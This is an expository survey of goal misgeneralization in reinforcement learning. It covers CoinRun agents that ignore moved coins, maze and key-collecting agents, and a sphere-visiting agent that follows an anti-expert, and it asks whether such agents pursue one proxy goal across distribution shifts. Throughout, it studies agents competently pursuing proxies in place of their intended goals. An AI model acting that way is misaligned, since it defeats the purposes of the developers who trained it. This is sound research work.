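# Do misgeneralizing reinforcement learning agents pursue the same proxy across many distribution shifts?

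## The question and the terms it needs

CoinRun is a simple platform video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of how well trained agents perform on levels they have not seen before. In each level, a character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it mostly ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

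An onlooker would probably say that the agent wants to go right, and that describes its behaviour in this test well enough. But the experimenters had changed one thing about the game, and they could also change the wall at the end, the direction in which the level runs, the look of the coin, or several of these at once. The question is whether "it wants to go right" would still describe the agent across many such changes. If so, people can use one well-chosen test to predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has tried. Otherwise, the phrase summarises a single experiment and is of little use for prediction.

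### Reward, policy and level

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number, called the reward, that depends on the outcome. A training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a learned rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. The CoinRun agent observes the picture on the screen, and its actions are the character's moves.

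Reward shapes the policy during training, but as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a trained system's actions no longer depend on the criterion that selected it. In a test level, the CoinRun agent runs whatever procedure earned reward in training, regardless of the reward for reaching the coin. Several quite different procedures may have earned the same reward in training.

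Training on many levels does not by itself narrow down the goals an agent might have learned. A program generates each CoinRun level, varying the obstacles and difficulty, and the agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained on the most levels saw about two million. No agent could get through that many by memorising a few sequences of moves. Yet every one of them had the coin at the far right. The held-out test levels came from the same generator, so an agent that ignored the coin could have passed by running right. The test still suited the researchers' purpose, which was to measure how far agents overfit to their training levels. But their description of the goal, to collect "the single coin that lies at the end of the level", does not separate the coin from its location.

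The intended goal is what the agent is rewarded for in training, which in CoinRun is collecting the coin. A proxy is something else that accompanied the reward in training and that the agent may pursue instead, such as the right-hand end of the level. A distribution shift is a difference between the training environments and those the agent meets afterwards, and a combined shift changes two or more features at once. Moving the coin is a useful single-feature shift because it produces distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Training diversity here means the share or range of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal do not coincide. The original CoinRun had almost none, despite its millions of levels.

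Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every condition that occurs in training. They prove that a training method with no preference among capable agents may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions. Since reward can't distinguish between these policies, something else must determine which one training produces. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) name two candidates: inductive biases, which are the built-in leanings of the network and its learning method, and chance, such as the random starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the random number that sets the starting weights and the sequence of levels, could therefore end in different policies.

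### Competent and incompetent failure

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts capably in a new environment but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. If the agent acts incompetently there, that is a capability failure. Shah and colleagues give an example of capability failure in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and standing there was not plausibly its goal. An agent that clears every obstacle in a level but runs past the coin it was meant to collect shows goal misgeneralization, because it still acts capably.

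To draw the line, one has to say when behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, and the published definitions do this differently. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run through a level. Either an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed policy with no aim. They diagnose goal misgeneralization if the policy earns little reward in the test and its runs are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward function *R* the agent might be pursuing, in the light of a run τ:

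$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Shah and colleagues' definition is looser about what counts as having a goal, but stricter about abilities. Behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. The same behaviour may be consistent with several goals, and the model need not represent any goal internally. But the model must still have the abilities the intended goal requires, meaning that a little further training would bring them out. An agent that had lost the ability to reach a coin in the new levels would count as a capability failure, even if its behaviour looked purposeful.

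Friedl and colleagues define a misgeneralizing agent as one that behaves optimally in the new conditions for some other goal and very badly for the intended one. That one other goal has to cover all the new conditions under consideration. This is a modest claim if the conditions are only levels with a moved coin, but a strong one if they also include mirrored levels, missing walls and new colours. An agent could satisfy the definition for each shift separately, with a different goal every time, and still fail it for all the shifts together.

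### One goal or several habits

The single-goal reading holds that one learned objective explains the agent's behaviour in all environments. The argument for it comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who consider trained systems that search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Because such a system computes its behaviour from that objective, they expect it to keep pursuing the objective after a distribution shift.

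Their toy example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it might reliably go to the doors or reliably go to the red objects. They do not describe an agent that goes to doors in some mazes and red objects in others. Their argument applies only if the trained system optimizes for something, which they say must be established rather than assumed. They also concede that it is unclear whether inner search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

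The rival reading is that the agent has context-bound heuristics, meaning several learned responses that are each triggered by particular features of the situation and don't serve a single objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe most living things in much this way. A plant, for example, carries out heuristics that evolution has selected, without trying to achieve anything. A CoinRun agent might similarly have separate habits of running across open ground, jumping at ledges and closing in on a coin a few steps away. In training these all led to the same spot, so nothing forced them to merge into a goal. Brown and Young (2026) start from a similar view in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They see no prior reason to expect coherent preferences when agents that learned to reach one object face two unfamiliar ones, because the training objective doesn't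 constrain that choice.

These readings lead to different predictions. If the agent pursues a single goal, a short description of that goal, written after the first test and left unchanged, should still predict its behaviour when other features change. For a combined shift, it should be enough to work out what the goal requires. If the agent relies on context-bound heuristics, its behaviour should vary with details that are irrelevant to the supposed goal, such as how close the coin lies to the path. Knowing what the agent did under each change alone then does not settle which heuristic will determine its behaviour when both changes occur together.

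Hubinger and colleagues note that any system, even a bottle cap, arguably has an objective in the trivial sense that it behaves as if it aimed to behave exactly as it does. One could likewise describe any bundle of habits as a single long goal with a clause for every circumstance. Pursuing a single goal therefore differs from having a bundle of habits only if the goal has to be reasonably short and someone has to state it before seeing the next test. How short is a matter of judgement, and an agent could well have one proxy that covers most shifts and a few habits that the proxy doesn't explain.

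### Four descriptions and four tests

A made-up case shows how much the answer depends on the choice of test. Suppose an agent can see the whole level and has trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is on the ground just in front of the end wall. Four possible descriptions of the agent are "go right", "go to the end wall", "go to the coin" and "respond to whichever cue is nearest". The last means that the agent takes a coin if one is within a few steps, goes up to an end wall if one is within a few steps, and otherwise runs right.

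In the first test, the coin moves to a ledge partway through the level, where no agent picks it up by accident. In another test, the end wall looks the same but the character can pass through it. In the mirrored level, the character starts at the far right, with a plain edge behind it, and the coin and the end wall are at the far left. Touching the coin ends the level, as in the real game.

| Description | Coin moved | Wall made passable | Level mirrored | Coin moved and wall made passable |
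|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | Passes the coin, stops at the end wall | Touches the coin | Pushes against the edge behind the start | Passes the coin, runs through the wall and on |
| Go to the end wall | Passes the coin, stops at the end wall | Touches the coin | Runs left, touches the coin | Passes the coin, stops at the wall |
| Go to the coin | Takes the coin | Touches the coin | Runs left, takes the coin | Takes the coin |
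| Respond to whichever cue is nearest | Takes the coin if the ledge is close to its path; otherwise stops at the end wall | Touches the coin | Pushes against the edge behind the start | Takes the coin if the ledge is close to its path; otherwise stops at the wall |

Moving the coin cannot tell "go right" from "go to the end wall". The two entries are identical, and a thousand more levels of the same kind would leave them identical. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: if both descriptions make a run equally probable, then

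$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{wall} \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wall})}$$

and whoever favoured "go right" before the experiment favours it exactly as much afterwards. The data have ruled out "go to the coin" and done nothing else for the choice between the two.

Making the wall passable doesn't distinguish the proxies on its own. The coin is still in front of the wall, so every version of the agent touches the coin and the level ends before the change to the wall can affect its behavior. If the coin is also out of the way, an agent that learned "go right" behaves differently from one that learned "go to the end wall."

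Mirroring the level also separates them, but the result is easy to misread. An agent that learned "go right" will push against the edge of the level for a thousand time steps, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a capability failure. The nearest-cue agent can also be misclassified. It looks like a wall-seeker when every coin is on a distant ledge and like a coin-seeker when every coin is close to its path, so the experimenter has to vary the distance to identify it.

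Separate tests with a moved coin and a mirrored level would be enough to tell these four candidates apart, provided the coin appeared both near the path and far from it. But the list was kept short, and other candidates are possible. A fifth, for example, is that the agent runs right in levels laid out as in training and heads for the coin in any other layout. No single change in the table would distinguish this agent from one that goes to the end wall, because both behave the same way when the coin moves, when the wall becomes passable and when the level is mirrored. Mirroring the level and moving the coin together would distinguish them, because the wall-seeker would run past the coin and the other agent would take it.

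### How a retelling picks a description

Writers describing the CoinRun test routinely make this choice, usually without saying so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, write that the agent ignored the moved coin and "navigated to its original location instead". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the agent learned to "go to the end of the level". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says it "just moves to the right".

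All of these are fair reports of where the agent ended up when the coin moved, but they describe different goals. An agent seeking the coin's original location would stop in front of a wall it could pass through, while an agent that just moves right would keep going. In a mirrored level, where the end is on the left, it is unclear whether the "original location" would be on the right, where the coin used to be, or beside the end wall. The sentence in the 2026 report appears in a box on how models acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions, so readers will naturally take the location to be the goal.

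Langosco and colleagues were more cautious, allowing that other objectives, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, might explain the same behaviour. They held that a plausible proxy was enough for their purposes, though a further test with a passable wall led them to prefer "move right". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the survey's previous edition, defines goal misgeneralisation as a system following an objective correctly in training and then applying it in unintended ways elsewhere. This definition assumes the single-goal reading, since an agent made up of context-bound heuristics would have no such objective to apply.

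## Demonstrations that change one feature of the environment

Descriptions such as "it wants to go right" rest on a handful of experiments in simple simulated worlds. Langosco and colleagues ran four of them and trained their agents in nearly the same way each time. They used games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. Their learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains two outputs together, an "actor" that picks the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training. Unless they state otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. They report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds.

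The network was convolutional, a type suited to images, and had no memory. At each step it received the current screen image and produced a move. Such an agent cannot remember passing a coin or carry out a plan formed ten steps earlier. It keeps heading for the same place only if each new image along the way leads to another move in that direction. Lack of memory alone does not rule out having a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the example of the move-picking network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It plays at a high level without looking ahead, and "it wants to win" is still a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

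### Moved coins and moved cheese

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun to a random reachable spot and left the starting side, obstacles, enemies and wall unchanged. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin, but the agent mostly ran past it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and published videos in which the agent reaches the end without the coin and the episode runs out of time with no reward.

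An agent that couldn't see coins would still run into some of them, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by counting hits on an invisible coin. Their trained agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline implies, so the coin apparently had a little influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. It is therefore accurate to say that the agents in the repetition ignored the coin, but slightly too strong to say so of the original agent. A separate habit of taking very close coins would produce a small attraction like the one in the original experiment, though the published rates do not show where the coins collected beyond the baseline were.

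Moving the coin doesn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment has the same structure. The agent earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. In the test, the same program still generated the mazes, but the cheese could be anywhere. The agent went to the top right corner.

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier write-up by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), offered one explanation for both results, which is that the proxy is simple in terms of the agent's moves. In CoinRun, the agent only has to keep moving right. A commenter, adamShimi, rightly objected that getting to the corner of a maze seems much more complex than that. The route to the corner often leads left or down, so an agent that only moved up and right would get stuck. The maze agent must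 have learned something about routes, so "it goes to the top right corner" is a more substantial claim than "it goes right".

Seeking the top-right corner is still only one of several descriptions that fit the mouse's behaviour. The mouse might prefer branches that lead up and right and have learned to recognise dead ends, without seeking the corner itself. Or it might go to the corner unless the cheese lies close to its route. The experiment moved only the cheese, and the corner was reachable in every test maze, so the result doesn't show what the mouse would do if a wall closed the corner off or the maze continued beyond it.

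### Colour against shape

In the second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at a random place in each maze, so position could not serve as the proxy. They tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem, which had the same colour as the training line, in 89% of 102 runs. They left out runs in which the only way to the gem led through the red line.

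In the 2021 write-up, the agent was trained with a yellow gem and tested with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. Together with the other version, this result makes it unlikely that gems simply attract these agents.

The mazes and the agent's task of finding an object in them stayed the same, but the set of objects changed. In training, the agent was rewarded for collecting yellow lines. The test mazes contained none, so it is less obvious than in CoinRun that the agent made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralization if the designer meant the agent to collect lines and not gems. A designer who wanted yellow objects would consider the same runs a success.

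All the test objects were yellow or red, so the results cannot distinguish an agent that goes to yellow things, which is the natural description, from one that avoids red or responds to one of the image's colour channels. With 102 runs, a result of 89% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 94%. The exceptions could be random errors by an agent that goes to yellow things, but if they were mostly runs in which the red line was much nearer, the agent's choice also depends on distance. Brown and Young have since studied, in a simpler setting, how far an agent's training history predicts such choices between objects.

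### Keys that open nothing

The coin and the wall always appeared together in training, so a CoinRun agent could confuse them without losing reward. The keys-and-chests game differs because its proxy is only a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. An agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches, which earns no reward by itself. If the agent reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, one key disappears, and the agent earns a reward.

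Barnett suggested that an agent trained where keys are scarce would learn to gather keys, much as people whose ancestors lacked calories still crave them when food is plentiful. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then testing it with twice as many keys as chests. The rules, the look of the objects and the kind of maze stayed the same. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

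It is unclear how much reward the agent loses by collecting surplus keys. If the test only swaps the numbers of keys and chests, the agent can open as many chests as before. For example, it can open five chests with either five keys and ten chests or ten keys and five chests. Collecting surplus keys first delays the last chest, but the agent can still open it. PPO discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per time step in these experiments, so a delay of 100 steps reduces a chest's value by less than 10%. A level in which the agent collects surplus keys and then opens every chest is therefore barely a distinguishing level. The agent's total reward was nevertheless much lower in the test than in training, and a stranger behaviour may account for part of the gap.

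The game displays the keys the agent is carrying as small pictures in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures, leaving the remaining chests closed. It already had those keys, so a goal of having keys doesn't explain this behavior. A better description is something like "it moves towards things that look like keys". The two descriptions would rarely have predicted different behavior in training, because chests were everywhere and the agent soon used up any key it held.

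The agent may still want keys but mistake the display for part of the maze. The episode would then be partly a capability failure, similar to the one in which Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent got stuck after they turned its view upside down. Behaviour in this one setting fits both that account and one in which the agent wants pictures of keys. Moving the display to another corner, or leaving the pictures in place and removing every real key from the maze, could help distinguish the two. But the display attracts the agent in only a minority of episodes, and any single description, whether about keys or pictures of keys, has to explain why.

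Langosco and colleagues summarise the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". In the comments on the 2021 write-up, adamShimi proposed "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" and asked whether the agent goes on to open all the chests when the display does not distract it. Agents with these two objectives would behave much the same until the keys ran out. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. Without such a comparison, readers have to judge by eye how close the agent is to a pure key collector.

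### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a small environment in which an agent's apparent goal in the test lies between the intended goal and the proxy. The 14 by 14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for eating an apple. Monsters chase the agent, which loses 1 point in a collision unless it holds a shield. If it does, the monster and the shield both vanish. The agent sees the whole grid and the number of shields it holds, up to a maximum of ten. The best policy is to collect shields while any monsters remain, and then to collect apples.

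The main agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present. The test episodes lasted 200 steps. No one altered the grid, the objects or the rules, and the agent itself brought about the shift by destroying the monsters. It then continued to collect shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Yet it did switch partway. It gathered fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have done. (Longer training episodes remove the effect.)

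Shah and colleagues interpret this as a goal in the middle of a spectrum that runs from "shields only when there are monsters" to "shields always". But they trained ten agents with different seeds, excluded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight over 100 episodes each. An intermediate average could mean that every agent valued shields moderately. It could equally mean that some agents switched to apples completely and others hardly at all, or that individual agents took whichever object was nearer. In that last case, the agents would be following a context-dependent heuristic, without fixed relative values for shields and apples. Plotting each seed separately and varying the distance to the nearest apple would help distinguish these explanations.

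### A partner that leads the wrong way

In most of these cases, experimenters set out to produce a misgeneralizing agent. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent is an exception, because other researchers had trained it to learn by watching others. The correct order of the spheres changes every episode. The agent receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one, and it can observe the rewards it has received. In training, it sometimes had an expert partner that knew the order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

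In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a program that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than a policy that moves at random, though it still crossed the obstacles without difficulty. The landscape and the rewards were unchanged. Besides changing the partner's route, Shah and colleagues also stopped the partner from disappearing, so the agent had a bad example in front of it for the whole episode.

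The usual description of this agent is "follow the partner", but that doesn't cover the training episodes in which the partner vanished and the agent carried on from memory. "Repeat the order the partner shows" fits better overall. Both descriptions predict the same path when an anti-expert stays in view throughout. Alternatively, the agent may react to penalties, but only when it is alone. Removing the anti-expert halfway through would test this. An agent that repeats the order would keep making the same mistakes, while one that reacts to penalties when alone would begin to explore.

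These demonstrations don't show how often training produces an agent that pursues a proxy. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show misgeneralization. They suggest estimating what fraction of the features that stay constant in training cause misgeneralization when they vary in a test. Such a study would need a stated rule for recognising the agent's goal in each test, a judgment that the demonstrations above mostly leave to the observer.

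### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their formal rule, which weighs an "agent" explanation of a run against a "device" explanation, from the method of Orseau and colleagues. Nobody knows in advance which reward function or which device to use, so the method takes a weighted average over all the candidates of each kind, called a mixture. For a run τ through an environment, the two mixtures are

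$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here *R* is a reward function, *d* is a device, and the two η terms are their respective weights before the run. Langosco and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization only if reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

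The calculation uses a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals are to reach one particular accessible square, or to reach the intended goal wherever it is. An agent with a given goal takes a best step towards it, except that with probability ε it takes some other step, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. A device responds only to what is on the next square in the direction of its last move. The results are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

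| Kind of run | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal reached wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralization runs, the gap between 14.1 and 30 means that the behaviour is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. But Langosco and colleagues constructed these runs by hand instead of taking them from a trained agent. For misgeneralization, they moved the goal to a random square and drew the shortest path to its old position, imitating what the maze agent had done. For capability failure, they drew 50 random steps, switching to a memorised route if the steps crossed it. The table thus confirms that the calculation can tell a shortest path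 from a random walk. For the trained agents, the diagnosis still depends on observing their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible weights for the possible objectives are hard to choose.

The choice of devices also affects whether the comparison can distinguish a single goal from context-bound heuristics. A device that sees one square cannot find its way across a maze, so the agent mixture will score higher on almost any purposeful path. But the convolutional networks in the experiments saw the whole screen. Such a network could produce an efficient path without a single goal by combining habits, say one for corridors and another for nearby cheese. No device in the comparison comes close to that kind of policy, so a high score for the agent mixture doesn't rule it out.

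### Holding the goal fixed

Another reason a policy can pass this test without having one goal is that the definition scores each run separately, so a different reward function can support each run. Suppose an agent goes to the end wall in levels with a moved coin and to the coin in mirrored levels. Both runs look purposeful, so both favour the agent mixture, and the average does too. Shah and colleagues use a definition that also allows this, and they conclude that an agent's behaviour does not reveal a unique objective.

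In an example from Orseau and colleagues, whether a path is better explained by an agent or a device depends on whether the agent may change goals. The path heads for one balloon and, before reaching it, turns towards another. The device mixture scores 64.5 on this path, where lower is better. The agent mixture scores 30.3 if the agent may switch goals along the way, but 92.1 if it has to keep one goal throughout.

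Their switching happens within one run, but the idea carries over to a series of runs in different environments. If τ₁ to τₙ are runs under *n* different shifts, scoring them separately amounts to

$$P_{\text{free}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{R} p(\tau_i \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

whereas an agent with one goal throughout gives

$$P_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_{R} \eta(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\tau_i \mid R)$$

The two versions differ only in the order of the sum and the product. In the fixed version, a reward function has to fit every run, so a single run that is nearly impossible under it almost rules that function out.

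In an invented example, an agent is tested on ten levels, each with a different feature changed, and finishes each level at either the coin or the right-hand end. The two candidate goals have equal weight, and the agent reaches the place its goal requires 90% of the time. Under the free version, where the goal can differ between levels, any particular sequence of ten results has probability (½)^10, or about 0.001. Under the fixed version, where the goal stays the same, ten finishes at the right-hand end have probability 0.17, which is nearly 180 times as likely. If the agent finishes five levels at each place, the results are about 165 times as likely under the free version. An eight-to-two split is still about twice as likely under the fixed version, but a seven-to-three split is about four times as likely under the free version.

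The calculation treats the two odd runs in the eight-to-two case as slips. If both happened in levels where the coin was close to the agent's path, they would be evidence of a second habit, so a fair comparison has to include a candidate explanation that combines heuristics. The same bundle of heuristics must account for all ten runs. Longer bundles need a penalty, and Orseau and colleagues describe a standard one, in which a program of length ℓ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$.

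Each candidate goal must also mean the same thing in every environment. "Reach square (20, 20)" and "reach the coin" carry over to a new level in different ways, so researchers have to define each goal before the runs.

With enough control over the environments, this kind of testing can in principle identify an agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions behind that result. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design the test environments, and the agent must maximize its utility perfectly and generalize perfectly to new environments. The last assumption is in dispute here. Comparing fixed and free goals does not require it, because the fixed version will score poorly if the agent's goal changes between environments.

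### Degrees of goal-directedness

Other measures replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is the extent to which a supposed goal helps to predict what a system does. For a utility function *U*, they consider policies that achieve a given average utility and are otherwise as random as possible. They pick the one that best predicts the actual policy π and compare it with blind guessing:

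$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{situation}) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the decisions *D*, and |*D*| is the number of options in each. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

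An agent that behaves like the second mouse would score as weakly directed at cheese. A graded score like this suits mixed cases such as Monster Gridworld better than a yes-or-no verdict. But each score applies to only one distribution of situations. On ordinary CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would get the same score, because no policy achieves one without the other. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a "true" goal might be one that predicts behaviour well across distribution shifts, while a spurious goal predicts it only on a particular distribution. They leave testing this to future work.

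Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to arise from a less goal-directed way of generating policies. Their measure can indicate that a policy pursues a goal without identifying the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues would partly agree, since they call their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's starting assumptions. Observers with different assumptions can still test a specific proxy, such as "go right", by writing down what it predicts for a mirrored level and then running the agent.

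## Follow-up tests that change a second feature

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their CoinRun agent had learned to go right or to go to the end wall. They made the wall passable, expecting that a wall-seeking agent would still stop there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it each time, continuing to the right.

The coin must have been out of the way in these runs, or the level would have ended before the agent reached the wall. The test therefore combined two changes, a displaced coin and a wall that was no longer solid, and "go right" described the agent's behavior under both. A result of 114 out of 114 suggests a true rate above roughly 97% for this agent in such levels. The count excludes runs in which the character died or got stuck before reaching the wall, so it covers only what the agent does once it gets there.

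An agent that seeks the wall but neither stops at it nor comes back to it makes the same moves as an agent that goes right, and "go right" is the simpler description. The agent may still have been seeking the wall and lacked the skill to turn around. In training, the level ended as soon as the character touched the coin, so the agent never had to learn to stop at a wall and was never on the far side of one.

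The test does not distinguish an agent that learned "go right" from one that learned "go to the end of the level". *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about which goals training tends to select, points out that telling them apart would require a level with a different starting point or a different end.

### What the critic scores highly

PPO trains the actor with the help of the critic. After a move, the algorithm compares the outcome with what the critic had predicted. In its simplest form this comparison, the advantage of the move, is

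$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come in situation $s_t$, and γ is the discount factor, 0.999. If the advantage is positive, the move turned out better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes it more likely. In practice the algorithm combines these comparisons over many steps and limits how far one update can shift the policy. After training, the actor alone picks the moves. Experimenters can still look at the critic's estimates, but these no longer affect the agent's behavior.

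Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate peaked at about step 35, when the character stood just to the left of the wall, but the agent then walked on. So the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall or the spot in front of it. Bengio and colleagues' phrase about the coin's "original location" describes what the critic values fairly well, but not where the agent goes.

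It is less certain that the wall itself raises the estimate. Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel of an image affects the critic's output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Enemies and buzzsaws sometimes stood out too, and the maps left room for some influence of the coin. Such maps can mislead, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains with the video game Pong. An agent trained on Pong works out how high the ball is from the opponent's paddle, which the game moves up and down after the ball. The maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would assume that the agent follows the ball. Its reliance on the paddle could only be exposed by changing the game, for instance by freezing the opponent's paddle while the ball flies towards the agent. For the CoinRun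 critic, comparing images with and without a coin likewise gives better evidence than the maps.

The two outputs might diverge because only the critic needs to detect where the level ends. In the training levels, the actor's best choice is to keep moving right, however far away the coin is, but the value the critic has to estimate depends on that distance. With a reward of 10, a coin 200 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 8.2, and a coin ten steps away is worth about 9.9, before allowing for the risk of dying on the way. To estimate this well, the critic needs some sign that the end is near, and a big wall is easy to detect.

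Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea some general support. They compared agents whose actor and critic share the layers that process the image with agents whose actor and critic have separate layers. In PPO agents trained on Procgen games, separating the two reduced the actor's information about which training level the agent was in by 20% and raised the critic's by 35%. Separation also made the agent's last move easier to identify from the actor's internal features and harder to identify from the critic's. Their explanation is that an ideal actor keeps only the information needed to choose a move, while an ideal critic keeps the information needed to predict reward.

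The CoinRun agent is a less clear-cut case because its actor and critic shared one convolutional network, so any difference between them must come from how the final layers use the same features. Garcin and colleagues argue that shared features will generally not be ideal for both the actor and the critic, but they did not study moved coins or passable walls.

This mismatch is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the agent's goal by examining its network. The critic is the part of the network that most resembles a stored objective, since it estimates how promising the situation in each image is. A researcher who relied on it would have predicted that the agent stops at the wall. A defender of the single-goal reading can fairly reply that the critic is not part of the policy, and that the policy followed one proxy through both changes. But then the evidence for the proxy is entirely behavioural.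 Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could acquire the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right one.

### A preference for colour that was something else

In the maze experiment with coloured objects, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the colour of the line and found that many agents reversed their choice.

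The follow-up tests began with a repeat of the original experiment, which revealed a problem with the images. The software shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half of the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. In many of the original tests, then, the agent could see the gem but not the red line, which makes those tests weak evidence of which it prefers. The two yellow objects also had slightly different shades.

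Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, the objects stayed visible, and the colours were pure. Touching either object ended the episode. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes.

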